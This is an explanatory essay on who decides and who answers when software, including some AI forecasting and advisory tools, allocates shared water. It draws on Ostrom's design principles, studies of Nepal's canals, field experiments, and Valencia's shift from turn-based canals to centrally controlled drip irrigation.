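# Legitimacy and accountability when AI allocates water and other scarce shared resources

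## Shared water, eight design principles and what software decides

Rivers, canals and aquifers usually have many users, so the users or their governments need rules for who may take water, how much, and what happens to people who take more. Electricity in short supply raises much the same problem. Farmers in many places have managed their own water rules for generations, through meetings, elected guards and local courts. Software now does part of that work. Programs estimate from satellite images how much land a farm irrigates, compute how much water a reservoir should release, and open and close canal gates by remote control. Most of these programs use optimisation, image analysis or automatic control, and few learn from data and act alone. Using software can change who makes a decision and whether the people affected can contest it.

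Shared water is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to exclude people from it and one person's use leaves less for others. For example, two farmers share a canal, one upstream and one downstream. The pond at the head of the canal holds 16 units of water and will not be refilled that season. The farmers have agreed to take 4 units each early in the season and 4 units each late, and each harvests 10 sacks of grain. The 4 units per watering are an allocation, the amount a user may take in a given period, as distinct from a long-term right to a share.

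Suppose the upstream farmer takes 6 units in the early watering. The 2 extra units bring him 3 more sacks, but they leave the pond 2 units short for the late watering, when the grain is filling and water is worth more. If the farmers split the shortage equally, each loses 1 unit of water and 2 sacks. Overall, he gains one sack and she loses two. The same arithmetic holds if she takes more instead. The table gives the harvests in sacks, his first.

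| | She takes 4 early | She takes 6 early |
|---|---|---|
| He takes 4 early | 10 and 10 | 8 and 11 |
| He takes 6 early | 11 and 8 | 9 and 9 |

Taking 6 units earns a farmer one sack more than taking 4, whatever the neighbour does. So both take 6 and end the year with 9 sacks each, when they could have had 10 each by both taking 4.

Assuming an equal split makes the downstream farmer's position look better than it often is. On many canals the upstream farmer also reaches the water first in the late watering, and can take his full 4 units regardless of how much is left in the pond. If he takes 6 early and she keeps to 4, he then harvests 13 sacks and she harvests 6. Because he never experiences the shortage, an appeal to their common interest gives him little reason to take less. A rule enforced at his gate might restrain him, as might his need for something else that she can withhold.

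### Eight design principles

The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this pattern the tragedy of the commons in a 1968 essay, with herders on a shared pasture as his example. His model left out the possibility of the herders organising. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) recounts how later scholars objected that he had confused jointly managed commons with land open to anyone, and how he narrowed his argument to the "unmanaged commons" in 1998.

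Much of the evidence that users can organise came from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems in countries including Spain, Japan, Switzerland and the Philippines. She found eight features in the long-lasting institutions that users ran themselves, and these are her design principles. In plain words, with an irrigation example for each:

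1. Boundaries are clear, both of the resource and of the group that may use it. A canal group keeps a list of the fields it serves, and a field that is not on the list gets no water.
2. The rules fit local conditions. When the river runs low, every farmer's turn at the gate gets shorter.
3. Most people bound by the operating rules can take part in changing them, which is the principle of collective choice. The farmers vote each spring on the order of turns.
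4. The people who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them (user monitoring). The farmer whose turn comes next walks up the canal to see that her neighbour has closed his gate.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence (graduated sanctions). A farmer who waters past his turn pays a token fine the first time and loses a turn the third time.
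6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Two farmers who disagree about a turn get a hearing that week, near the canal, without lawyers.
7. The state recognises the users' right to organise. The irrigation ministry accepts the group's rota and does not impose its own.
8. In a larger system, the institutions nest in layers. Farmers on each branch canal run their branch, and delegates from the branches divide the main canal.

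Researchers have since tested whether groups that follow these principles do better, with Nepal's canals as an important case. The example of the two farmers shows why small fines can work when monitoring is good. When the farmers share the late shortage equally, taking too much gains a farmer one sack. If a guard catches every offence, a fine of just over one sack is enough to stop it. If he catches one offence in two, the fine must exceed two sacks, and if he catches one in ten, it must exceed ten, which is a whole year's harvest.

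Satellites and meters appeal to water agencies because, combined with automatic billing, they could make overuse unprofitable without any farmer's help. But half of Ostrom's eight design principles concern who may change the rules, who hears disputes, and which decisions stay with the people who use the canal.

### Legitimacy and accountability

A rule or decision is legitimate when it counts as rightful. It can count as rightful because the people bound by it accept it, which a survey or a record of compliance can show. It can also do so because it meets a stated moral standard, such as equal shares or priority for drinking water, which has to be shown by argument. A rule often has one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, farmers may accept an unfair rota because their grandparents did, or reject a fair one because an outsider wrote it.

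Political scientists also distinguish three grounds on which people judge a decision. Input legitimacy depends on who took part, such as whether downstream farmers had a vote. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the decision-makers worked, including whether they gave reasons, heard objections and treated like cases alike. Output legitimacy depends on what the decision achieved for the harvest, the river or the aquifer. A computed reservoir schedule may raise every harvest on the canal, and so do well on output legitimacy, even if no farmer took part in making it.

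Software makes it easy to produce acceptance without participation. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, criticise a school of online community design that recommends participation because it makes rules look legitimate and so raises compliance. They point out that suggestion boxes, ticket trackers and non-binding polls can bring that benefit, so the argument supports only a superficial commitment to participation. They ask designers to provide a "constitutional layer", meaning rules about who may change the rules and by what steps. Their cases are cryptocurrencies, cannabis-tracking software and Minecraft servers rather than irrigation, but they draw on Ostrom's theory. An irrigation app with a complaints button poses the same problem, because the button may calm farmers but gives them a say only if somebody has a duty to act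 on their complaints.

Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. The definition most scholars use comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, and describes a relationship between a decision-maker and a forum, such as a court, a council or a users' meeting. The decision-maker must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may face consequences. A canal guard who reports to the farmers' assembly each month, takes questions about a missing hour of water and can lose his post meets every part of the definition. An agency that publishes its gate readings meets only the requirement to explain. A helpline lets water users ask questions, but if the staff who answer cannot correct an allocation and nobody above them reviews their work, no consequences follow. A program cannot lose a post or pay a fine, so accountability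 for an automated canal depends on which person or agency answers for it.

For any shared canal, river or grid, it therefore helps to ask who writes the sharing rule, who measures use, who punishes violations, who hears appeals, and what happened to the resource.

### Five tasks that software can take over

"Automated allocation" covers measuring, forecasting, choosing shares, delivering and punishing. A water authority can hand one of these jobs to software and keep the rest.

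Measuring means finding out how much water there is and who uses it. It bears most directly on the principle of user monitoring, and also on clear boundaries, since a meter or satellite image can reveal an unregistered well. In many places nobody measures water use at all, so software would not be replacing monitoring by neighbours. According to Rural 21's *Dossier*, in most low- and middle-income countries groundwater goes largely unmonitored, registers of water concessions are out of date, and most farm withdrawals fall outside formal accounts. Remote sensing, which estimates crops, irrigated area or water use from satellite images, may give such places their first record, and whoever holds that record would have an advantage in later disputes.

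Forecasting affects how well rules fit local conditions, because a rota that suits a wet year fails in a dry one. It is also the task where machine learning is most clearly established. The US Geological Survey's River DroughtCast predicts abnormally low river flow across the country up to 90 days ahead, as Informed Infrastructure's *New AI Tool Forecasts Drought 90 Days Ahead Nationwide* reports. *New River Forecast Model Integrates Artificial Intelligence for Better Water Management* describes the addition of AI to the US agriculture department's snow survey, which estimates spring and summer runoff in the western states. A forecast is only information until somebody writes a rule that ties allocations to it. After that, forecast errors change how much water people are allocated. If the two farmers' rule follows the forecast, and the forecast is 12 units when 16 will come, each farmer plans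 for 6 units and plants too little.

Choosing shares is the task closest to politics. The typical tool is an optimiser, a program that searches for the allocation or rule that scores best on stated objectives. Suppose the two farmers have 12 units to divide, and her soil returns 2 sacks per unit while his returns 1. To maximise the total harvest, the optimiser gives her all 12 units, so she harvests 24 sacks and he harvests none. To maximise the smaller of the two harvests, it gives him 8 units and her 4, and each harvests 8 sacks. Equal shares of water would give him 6 sacks and her 12. The search is correct every time, but whoever picked the objective settled the outcome. The principle at stake is collective choice, which concerns whether the farmers could have picked the objective and whether they can change it next year. Fit with local conditions matters too, because the program accounts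 only for the differences between fields that somebody has entered.

Delivering means moving the water with motorised gates, pumps and valves. A gate that closes automatically once a farmer has had his allocation prevents him from taking more, so his neighbour has no reason to check. The gate therefore replaces user monitoring. A control room at the head of the system may also bypass the groups that run the branch canals, which weakens nesting. Frey and colleagues warn that code is precise and rigid, so it enforces rules exactly as written and handles unforeseen situations badly. A guard who finds a collapsed bank can let a farmer take water for an extra hour, but a timed valve shuts on schedule unless somebody with the right access overrides it.

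Punishment can mean a fine, a cut in next season's allocation or disconnection. Automating it affects two of the design principles, graduated sanctions and dispute settlement. Software can apply a rising scale of fines as easily as a flat one, so the first penalty can still be mild. The people who set up the system decide whether a farmer with a faulty meter gets a hearing before the water is cut off.

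The state's recognition of users' right to organise is not tied to any single task. It comes under strain when an agency buys one system for everything and the irrigators' own association becomes a customer of that system.

### Where AI in the strict sense stands in 2026

Water managers use machine-learning systems, including the language models behind chatbots, mainly as sources of information. Even in that role, adoption lags behind what the technology can do. The review *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) found that AI tools for leak detection and demand forecasting are maturing technically but remain largely absent from the communities where data centres put the most stress on supply.

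The International Water Management Institute (IWMI), a research centre in the agricultural network CGIAR, has announced a tool for rivers that cross borders under the headline *MaiWater AI to strengthen water management across transboundary river basins*. It is unclear from the headline whether the tool advises or decides. IWMI's WaterCopilot, which may or may not be related to MaiWater, advises. IWMI built it with Microsoft for the Limpopo river basin, which supports 18 million people in South Africa, Botswana, Zimbabwe and Mozambique, according to IWMI's *Limpopo River Basin*.

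When a water manager types a question in ordinary language, WaterCopilot searches an index of policy documents or queries live databases of rainfall, reservoir levels and irrigation. A language model then composes an answer from the results and lists its sources. WaterCopilot also issues alerts when a reading crosses a set threshold, such as the flow a river needs to stay healthy. In *WaterCopilot*, Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues (2026) scored the system at 0.80 out of 1 on RAGAS, an automated test of whether answers address the question and draw on relevant material. The score doesn't measure whether anyone managed the river better. They also report that the system has trouble with technical documents in languages other than English. The basin includes Portuguese-speaking Mozambique, so this weakness could bias the shared information towards the other three countries.

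IWMI and the Limpopo Watercourse Commission, the four countries' joint body, have since rolled out the assistant in all four. WaterTechOnline's *AI-powered tools to manage water in Africa* describes a workshop in Mozambique where the states' technical representatives also drew up priority scenarios for a separate AI-assisted model of the basin. The workshop involved governments directly and farmers only indirectly, if at all.

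Virginia Tech's model comes closer to choosing how much water each user gets. Feras Batarseh, Lauren Pincus and Dan Sobien analysed chip factories, irrigation patterns and water stress in all 50 US states. They built a causal model, which estimates the effects of a change, whereas an ordinary predictive model extends past patterns. It can estimate how a new chip factory in Arizona would affect irrigation in neighbouring states. According to Where the Food Comes From's *AI Model Helps Balance Water Needs For Farms And Semiconductor Growth* (2026), it produces optimised recommendations for each state, meant for state water managers and federal agencies, so officials still make the decisions. But the recommendations reflect a view about who should gain. Batarseh suggests that if smart irrigation saves 10 or 20 per cent of farm water, the saving "gives room for other industries like semiconductor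 manufacturing". The same water could stay in the aquifer or go to farmers who run short. An objective that counts growth and water stress does not obviously account for a farmer's claim to the water she has saved.

In the Philippines, the National Irrigation Administration, the state agency that runs the large canal systems, is working with the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) on a monitoring display that uses traffic-light colours, with green for sufficient water and red for an empty canal. The system combines field readings, data entry and satellite images. It will support a method in which farmers periodically let their rice fields dry out before flooding them again, which saves water and cuts methane. IRRI's *AI and digital tools to drive gains in climate resilience* (2026) described the display in August as still under development. The display informs water managers but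 does not set anyone's share. The project used machine learning in a separate analysis, which identified nitrogen fertiliser as the main reason rice yields in two irrigation systems fell short of what the land could produce.

The agency also runs a command centre that tracks dam levels and uses AI weather forecasts to give farmers planting calendars, according to the rather promotional *NIA caps 2025 with excellent governance rating*. These calendars are also advice, but they come from the agency that controls the main canals, and a farmer who plants three weeks late may miss the water.

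## Farmer-run irrigation in Nepal and tests of the design principles

In Nepal, farmers run some canals and the government's Department of Irrigation runs others, so researchers can compare the two. Farmers built most of the older systems, before the state began to develop irrigation through its five-year plans. Regmi reports in *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* that farmers' canals still contribute about three times as much to irrigated farming as the state's do. The comparison involves no software, but it gives a level of performance that an automated replacement should reach, and some idea of how farmers reached it.

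Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital to Outperform Agency Managed* reported on 231 irrigation systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by the irrigation department. Her team first coded 135 written case studies onto a standard form. The case studies often lacked information the form required, so researchers visited 80 systems to fill gaps, check the earlier coding and add new cases.

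They judged each system on the condition of its works, how much of the water entering at the head reached the tail, and cropping intensity (the number of crops a field carries in a year). The farmer-run systems did better on average on all three. About 97 of the 183 farmer-run systems (53 per cent) delivered adequate and predictable water at the tail end, compared with about 5 of the department's 48 (11 per cent). Nearly half of the farmer-run systems did not, and Ostrom acknowledged that some had collapsed altogether.

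The gap persists in the dry months, when water matters most. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), Ostrom and Gardner found that about three times as many farmer-run systems as state-run ones got abundant water to the tail end of their canals in winter and spring. The political scientist Wai Fung Lam used the Nepal data to build composite scores for maintenance, delivery and farm output, and the farmers' systems scored significantly higher on each. He also found that farmers on their own systems broke the rules less and trusted one another nearly twice as much as those on state-run systems.

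The difference between farmer-run and state-run systems held when the team added larger farmer-run systems and smaller state-run ones. They added these in response to an early objection from John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which paid for part of the fieldwork, that size could explain the difference, because small canals are easier to run and farmers tend to run the small ones. The difference also held after the team controlled for slope and other physical features. But nobody assigned canals to farmers or officials at random, and the department may have taken on the more difficult rivers. A canal that villagers abandoned years ago is also less likely to appear in a database than a struggling state canal that still has a budget.

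### Why modern headworks could hurt the tail end

Most of the state-run systems had steel gates and cement-lined canals, while many farmer-run ones had dams of mud and wood. Ostrom's team found that canals with permanent headworks, the structures that divert river water into the canal, performed worse than those without, but that fully lined canals performed well.

The example of two farmers who share a pond shows how better headworks can do harm. If the upstream farmer never feels the shortage, he takes extra water and harvests 13 sacks while the downstream farmer harvests 6. Suppose the pond is fed by a brushwood dam that floods wash out every year, and rebuilding it takes both of them. Without her help, neither has any water. Each spring, before the work starts, she can demand that he keep to his 4 units of water, and he would rather do that and harvest 10 sacks than harvest nothing. If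 he breaks his word in summer, she can refuse to help the next year. A concrete dam doesn't need yearly rebuilding, so she loses this threat and he can go back to harvesting 13 sacks.

Ostrom described the same bargain in Nepal's farmer-run systems, where farmers settle water shares and labour duties together at annual meetings. Head-end farmers can't supply enough labour alone, so tail-end farmers have a real say. Maintenance on the department's canals needs much less of the farmers' labour, so head-end farmers can soak their fields before letting any water pass. Water fees could have given tail-end farmers some leverage, but the state did not collect them uniformly or spend them on the canal they came from. Lining a canal helps tail-end farmers differently, by cutting leakage so that more water reaches them.

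Lam (1996), in *Improving the performance of small-scale irrigation systems*, also argued that technical investment can widen the differences in interest among irrigators and so weaken their incentive to maintain the irrigation works. These differences depend on a farmer's position on the canal as well as on wealth. *The Drama of the Commons* (National Academies, 2002) points out that position brings strategic opportunities that a rich farmer elsewhere does not have.

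Before the Chiregad project in the Dang district, which the US aid agency funded, farmers ran five separate irrigation systems, and all five villages received adequate water. The department built permanent headworks and lined canals and appointed a new users' committee, but included none of the five systems' water managers. Regmi recounts that afterwards only three of the five villages received water consistently. The new committee did not function, and the old organisation was weaker than before. The case shows that better works are not enough to secure a reliable supply, but the project changed the works and the committee together, so their effects cannot be separated.

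It does not follow that mud dams are a good policy. Meinzen-Dick (2022) describes many of Nepal's systems as needing a lot of labour and skill, both to run the canal and to run the water users' association, the irrigators' own organisation. Tail-end farmers get their bargaining power from the labour they contribute, and a village whose young people leave for jobs elsewhere has less labour to contribute. Ostrom thought that modern works could raise performance if the builders first learned what rights and duties the farmers already had.

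### How the principles hold up across 77 cases

The Nepal evidence comes from one country and tests user management as a whole more than any single design principle. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined the principles one by one. They collected 91 studies of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation, and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, and the 24 irrigation studies averaged 3.92. Nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

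They also coded 77 cases as successes or failures of long-term management where the evidence was clear, and recorded whether each feature was present. They split three of the principles in two for this coding. For each feature, the table counts only the cases with enough information on it.

| Feature | Successful groups that had it | Failed groups that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear list of users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
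| Clear boundary of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Active monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick, cheap dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
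| State recognition of the right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The two rows on monitoring are the most relevant to a water agency thinking of buying satellites or meters. More than a third of the failed groups had active monitors, but only one failed group in nine had monitors who were users or answered to them. The numbers are small and the two rows draw on different sets of cases, but they suggest that it matters a good deal whom the monitors answer to. In one forest in the hills of Nepal, every household paid towards two guards and the users supervised them. In another, Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to cut too much by the end of the study.

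Support is weakest for nested layers, where supporting cases outnumber contradicting ones by only two to one and the link with success narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. State recognition and clear resource boundaries do little better. Most successful groups had state recognition, but so did 13 of the 20 failures, so it may help a group survive but is far from sufficient. Graduated sanctions also have only moderate support. In a study of villages in western Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating agreement and had little use for penalties, which may be one reason.

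Ostrom's sample of surviving institutions can't show that failed ones lacked the same features. The review partly meets this objection because it includes many failures. Cox and colleagues also checked whether researchers found the principles because they were looking for them. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97, slightly above the 3.60 for those that explicitly evaluated them, and the difference was not significant. But the review still depends on which commons researchers chose to write about and what they wrote.

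Local elites present a harder problem, because a group can satisfy the collective-choice principle on paper while its richest members decide everything. If membership of an irrigators' assembly follows land titles and the titles are in men's names, a researcher coding the case may still record that most users can take part. One comparison of households on canals under different forms of ownership found weak access to water among tail-end farmers, small farmers, households headed by women, and Dalits, who stand at the bottom of the caste order. Regmi's own study of the Chitwan district found less collective action where incomes were more unequal. These findings are evidence against any claim that user-run irrigation is necessarily fair, but they do not show that the state does better. In the household comparison, access was significantly better on the farmer-run system than on the others.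 The Nepal averages compare the head of a canal with its tail, so they can't be used to tell who goes short within a village.

Critics also doubt that rules from small groups carry over to large resources. Regmi found no link between group size and cooperation in Chitwan, and farmers have run Nepal's large Chhatis Mauja scheme for decades, but both examples are local. Cox and colleagues had no large-scale cases to analyse, although they thought it plausible that fair cost-sharing, dispute settlement and participation also matter at higher levels. Studies of canals provide little evidence about users who share a river across several states and will never meet.

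### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Researchers who compare cases can also mistake an effect for a cause. In a study of 95 community forests in India, the forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards after their forest had deteriorated. Experiments avoid this problem when the researcher decides which groups get which rules.

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published a series of laboratory experiments in 1992. Eight people sat at computer terminals and received tokens every round. They could put each token into a safe investment with a fixed return or into a common pool, where the return per token fell as the group put in more. After each round they learned the group's total but not what any one person had done.

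With the payoffs the experimenters chose, the group's gain from the pool, beyond what the safe investment would have paid, was proportional to T × (72 − T), where T is the total number of tokens in the pool. The gain is largest, at 1,296, when T is 36, an average of 4.5 tokens for each of the eight players. Each player receives a share of the gain in proportion to her tokens. If one player puts in 8 while the other seven average 4.5, T rises to 39.5. Her gain rises from 162 to 260, while the others' average gain falls from 162 to about 146. Once everyone responds to this incentive, the group settles at 8 tokens each, where no player can gain by changing only her own choice (a Nash equilibrium). T is then 64 and the group's gain is 512, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

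Groups that could not talk did even worse than this. The experimenters let other groups meet face to face after ten rounds and return to their terminals to decide in private. Joint returns rose substantially, although the standard theory predicts that talking will change nothing when nobody can enforce a promise. The players agreed on a strategy, mostly kept to it, and scolded the unidentified offenders when the total came in too high.

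Fines worked badly when players could not talk. Each fine cost the punisher a fee, yet players fined each other far more than the theory predicts. The pool yielded more, but the fees and fines used up much of the benefit. A few fines seemed to be revenge for earlier ones. Groups that could talk and then chose to adopt their own system of penalties did best, reaching 90 per cent of the best possible return after subtracting the fines. Some of that success may not be due to the penalties, because groups that agree to adopt them may have been more cooperative from the start.

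### An outside rule in Colombia

Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis took a similar game to rural Colombia in 2000, with players who depended on local resources. Each player decided how much time to spend in a forest, where spending more time benefited the player but hurt the group. After ten rounds, players in five villages could talk to one another. In five other villages, the experimenters instead limited each player to the amount of time that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round. Players caught exceeding the limit lost part of their earnings, and the others didn't learn of the penalty.

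Players under the regulation took more from the forest than players who could talk and had no regulation. The difference between the two sets of villages may reflect both a benefit from talking and harm from the rule. Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the rule had displaced restraint, with players thinking less about the group and more about their own gain. Other researchers have observed similar displacement elsewhere.

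The low inspection rate was realistic for rural areas, but it limits what we can learn from the experiment about automation. In the two-farmer example, a fine must exceed 16 sacks to deter violations when the chance of detection is 1 in 16, but a small fine is enough when a meter catches nearly every violation. The experiment does not show whether an outside rule enforced by such a meter would also displace restraint, or whether losing that restraint would matter as long as the meter worked.

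### Community monitoring in six countries

In 2021, Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues tested whether outsiders can start user monitoring where none exists. They coordinated randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, covering resources from groundwater to forests. Governments or non-governmental organisations introduced monitoring in 400 communities, with another 347 for comparison. EGAP, the research network behind the trials, reports in its brief *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* that, across the six trials, monitoring significantly reduced use of the resource and raised people's knowledge of its management and their satisfaction with it. The effects were modest, but they are the best answer to the objection about survivors because the communities that received the programme were chosen at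 random.

The average includes a poor result from Brazil. In the dry state of Ceará, communities depend increasingly on groundwater but do not monitor it. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that uptake was low among the 80 communities that received the programme, despite careful implementation. It was lowest where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, and where there were physical barriers to measuring. A sensor could remove some of the physical barriers, but people would still have to coordinate.

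Together with the Colombian experiment, the trials suggest that outside involvement need not weaken cooperation. The Colombian players received a limit they had no part in setting and could not discuss, whereas the communities in the six countries received help to do their own checking.

### What an automated system must match

The evidence suggests several predictions that researchers can test when an agency automates a canal, pump or meter. All are extrapolations from settings without automation, and results from automated settings could overturn them.

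If automation replaces farmers' labour and gives tail-end farmers nothing in its place, their share of dry-season water will probably fall, even if the canal delivers more in total. Giving them a guaranteed share in the gate schedule, a vote on that schedule, or responsibility for a fee the canal needs to operate should prevent this. To test these predictions, researchers would need to compare the automated canal with similar canals that were not automated. They should also report results separately for small farms, households headed by women and low-caste households, since an average for the tail end can hide how each group fares.

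The same meters should reduce overuse more when the readings go to the users, and the people who run the meters are accountable to those users, than when the readings go only to an agency. If agency-only metering works equally well, the monitoring results in the 77 cases reflect something else about those groups, perhaps that well-organised users hire their own guards.

A limit imposed from outside and rarely enforced by inspection should do worse than an agreement that the users reach by talking. If detection is nearly certain, use should fall whatever the farmers think of the rule, and any loss of voluntary restraint would show only when the equipment fails. Power cuts and broken meters therefore offer a useful test. If farmers take more water during a failure than farmers on comparable canals without meters, metering has made them less restrained.

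Farmers should be better off, after paying any fines, under a scale of fines they have discussed and voted for than under the same scale imposed from above. Cooperative groups may be more likely to vote for fines, so a trial could rule out this explanation by imposing the scale one group chose on another group picked at random.

Access to data will probably achieve little where nobody does the work of organising people. An agency that gives 80 villages a display of their groundwater levels should therefore count how many still discuss the readings a year later, and check whether those villages pump less.

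## Valencia: the water court and centrally controlled drip irrigation

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia have shared the river Turia through user-run canals since the Middle Ages, and Ostrom counted them among her long-lasting institutions. Since about 2000, many of the surrounding region's irrigation communities (the Spanish form of water users' association) have replaced open canals with pressurised pipes that drip water onto the roots of each tree. In the most automated ones, staff set a timetable centrally and a control system opens the valves. The system does not learn from data or decide who deserves water. These conversions let researchers see what happened to turns, guards and meetings once machines delivered the water. But the conversions they studied most closely were on the river Júcar and in other nearby valleys, not on the canals of Valencia's water court.

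### Fixed turns and a Thursday court

Ten communities irrigate the Huerta, the plain around the city. Permanent weirs divide the river among their main canals in fixed percentages. Ortega Reig (2015), in *Collective management of irrigation in eastern Spain*, describes how the water then moves down each canal field by field. A farmer who arrives late has to wait, and if the neighbour below has already finished, she loses her turn until the next round. She can take as much water as her crop needs, within limits set by the customary size of furrows and basins. Farmers care most that every field gets water equally often, which in a normal dry season means once every week or two.

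Each community elects a síndic, a farmer who serves without a salary, and employs full-time guards (ditch-riders) who distribute the water. The síndics of eight communities sit as the Water Tribunal, which has met outside the cathedral every Thursday at noon for over 700 years. It hears disputes orally and in public, though cases are rare. Moncada, the largest community, has its own court.

During the drought of 2005 to 2008, the river authority told the communities to halve their water use. Moncada and the other nine normally irrigate at the same time, each side taking about half the river. The síndics adapted an old drought rule, *la dobla*, under which Moncada took the whole river one week and the others took it the next. When a river runs at half its usual flow, a canal that gets double its usual share carries about as much water as normal. So most farmers could water much as before,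 but every two weeks instead of every week.

Moncada also limited its orange trees, which withstand drought well, to one watering every 45 days. Its leaders did not hold a vote, but farmers seem to have accepted the limit, partly because most grew some citrus and could buy water from wells. Other communities had less access to wells. About 60 per cent of Quart's land was out of reach of any private well, and many farmers without access thought groundwater should belong to everyone.

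### Monitoring by the next farmer in line

A farmer whose turn comes next has to be at her field before her neighbour finishes. While she waits, she can see how long he waters, and every extra minute he takes delays her. The farmer below her then watches her in the same way. This monitoring takes almost no extra effort because farmers already have to wait their turn, and the person best placed to see an offence is also the one it harms. Because few offences go unseen, fines can stay small, as in the example of the two farmers.

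This monitoring depends heavily on the fixed order. Once some fields skipped rounds under the orange rule, farmers could no longer tell as easily whose turn it was. Farmers and officials told Ortega Reig that monitoring had to intensify, and some said most of the extra work fell on the guards.

Ostrom used fifteenth-century records from nearby Castellón, which the historian Thomas Glick had studied, to estimate how often farmers broke the rules. Farmers there irrigated more than 25,000 times a year and received about 200 fines, or about one for every 125 waterings. Ostrom regarded the fines in such communities as mild. *Water Theft As Social Insurance* summarises her view that mild penalties can keep offences rare where offenders also face shame and ostracism.

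The Water Tribunal's records show even fewer offences. Between 1945 and 2002 it fined an average of 15.6 farmers a year for stealing water, or about 2 for every 10,000 of the more than 90,000 waterings a year. Moncada's court handled 8 complaints of theft in six normal years and 16 in six drought years. Since farmers irrigate less often in a drought, the rate of complaints per watering more than doubled.

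Court records leave out thefts that nobody reported and quarrels that neighbours settled themselves. But 94 per cent of the 113 people Ortega Reig and her colleagues interviewed also thought theft was rare. Nearly half of them were síndics or guards, who have reason to speak well of the system. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) questions the broader picture of these canals as democratic, stable and run by small farmers, a picture Ostrom drew largely from earlier scholars.

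### From turns to a timetable

In drip systems with central control, no farmer has to wait for her neighbour to finish. *Institutional and management implications of drip irrigation introduction in collective irrigation systems* (Ortega-Reig, Sanchis-Ibor and colleagues, 2017) examines the introduction of drip in three irrigation systems, and Ortega Reig's thesis reports the fieldwork in detail. In the summers of 2011 and 2012 the researchers interviewed 82 farmers, 70 of whom had drip irrigation, and the managers of five associations. Drip had been installed on 22 per cent of the land served by the Acequia Real del Júcar, a canal begun in 1258. The figure was 61 per cent for the communities on the Júcar-Túria canal, built in 1978, and 96 per cent for those in Vall d'Uixó, which rely on groundwater.

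Before the conversion, farmers asked for water when it was due in their area, and it passed from upstream plots to downstream ones. In the automated sectors, the association now sets the timing and dose for each area and crop, based on how much water the crop should need. Farmers can ask for more, less or none. At the Acequia Real, such changes to the schedule made up about 70 per cent of reported problems.

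Some farmers on the Júcar-Túria canal have kept more control. In certain sectors they open their valves by hand within set hours, and where the network runs by gravity they can irrigate whenever they like. In Vall d'Uixó, a valve closes automatically once a plot reaches its daily maximum. A court can be more flexible than an automatic valve. *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, which studies trials of farmers in the Spanish town of Mula, argues that a community can be better off if it allows some offences.

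One technician described what he called "psychological" irrigation, which meant watering earlier in the season or giving crops more than they needed. This spared the association many complaints. Farmers still had some influence over the dose through complaints, but the extra irrigation used some of the water the system was supposed to save.

Some farmers also worked around the design by using furrows as well as drip where the old canals were still usable. At least 10 per cent of those interviewed did this, most of them regularly. In the dry summer of 2012, drip alone could not meet demand in one sector, so the Acequia Real also flooded fields, but it had to clean the old channels first.

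Fertiliser caused more conflict, because the associations add it to the water centrally. About 63 per cent of farmers also added their own. Many disliked having no say over the central dose and not knowing how much fertiliser was added or when. *The landing of parachuted technology* (Poblador, Sanchis-Ibor and Kuper, 2021) describes two of the region's communities where farmers' representatives had chosen central fertilising. It made mixed and organic farming harder, and the paper reports that the communities had to redesign their systems to recover control.

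### Fewer irrigators, larger associations

Under the old system, many associations employed people to open gates and water the plots. After the conversion to drip, the number of these workers fell by 40 to 100 per cent, while the associations hired more technicians. The central board of the Acequia Real runs the drip sectors directly. Its 21 local boards used to manage irrigation in their own villages and call an irrigation jury to settle disputes. It is unclear what the local boards will do as drip spreads.

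Associations also merged, and in Vall d'Uixó their number fell from 19 to 12. The new network there stopped using the saltiest wells. Farmers on the Júcar-Túria canal who wanted drip irrigation had to give up some of their shares in small well associations, equivalent to two hours of water per hectare. This made the larger associations major shareholders in many of the wells, and one interviewee called the control of water there an oligarchy.

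None of the associations had rewritten its bylaws to suit drip irrigation. A board member at the Acequia Real said it was "much more difficult to change the bylaws than to shift to drip irrigation", because the bylaws fix how much voting power each area has. The formal rules on who decides had stayed the same while daily decisions moved to the central board and its staff.

Even so, most farmers liked the result. Of the 70 with drip, 47 preferred it to the old method, 11 thought it worse and 11 saw no difference. They no longer had to be in the field to irrigate, and some were glad that they didn't have to argue with anyone to get water. Monitoring by neighbours takes little extra effort when farmers have to be in the field anyway, but having to be there is a burden, and these farmers were happy to avoid it. Others found drip less convenient than promised, because they had to check for clogged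 filters every three to five days.

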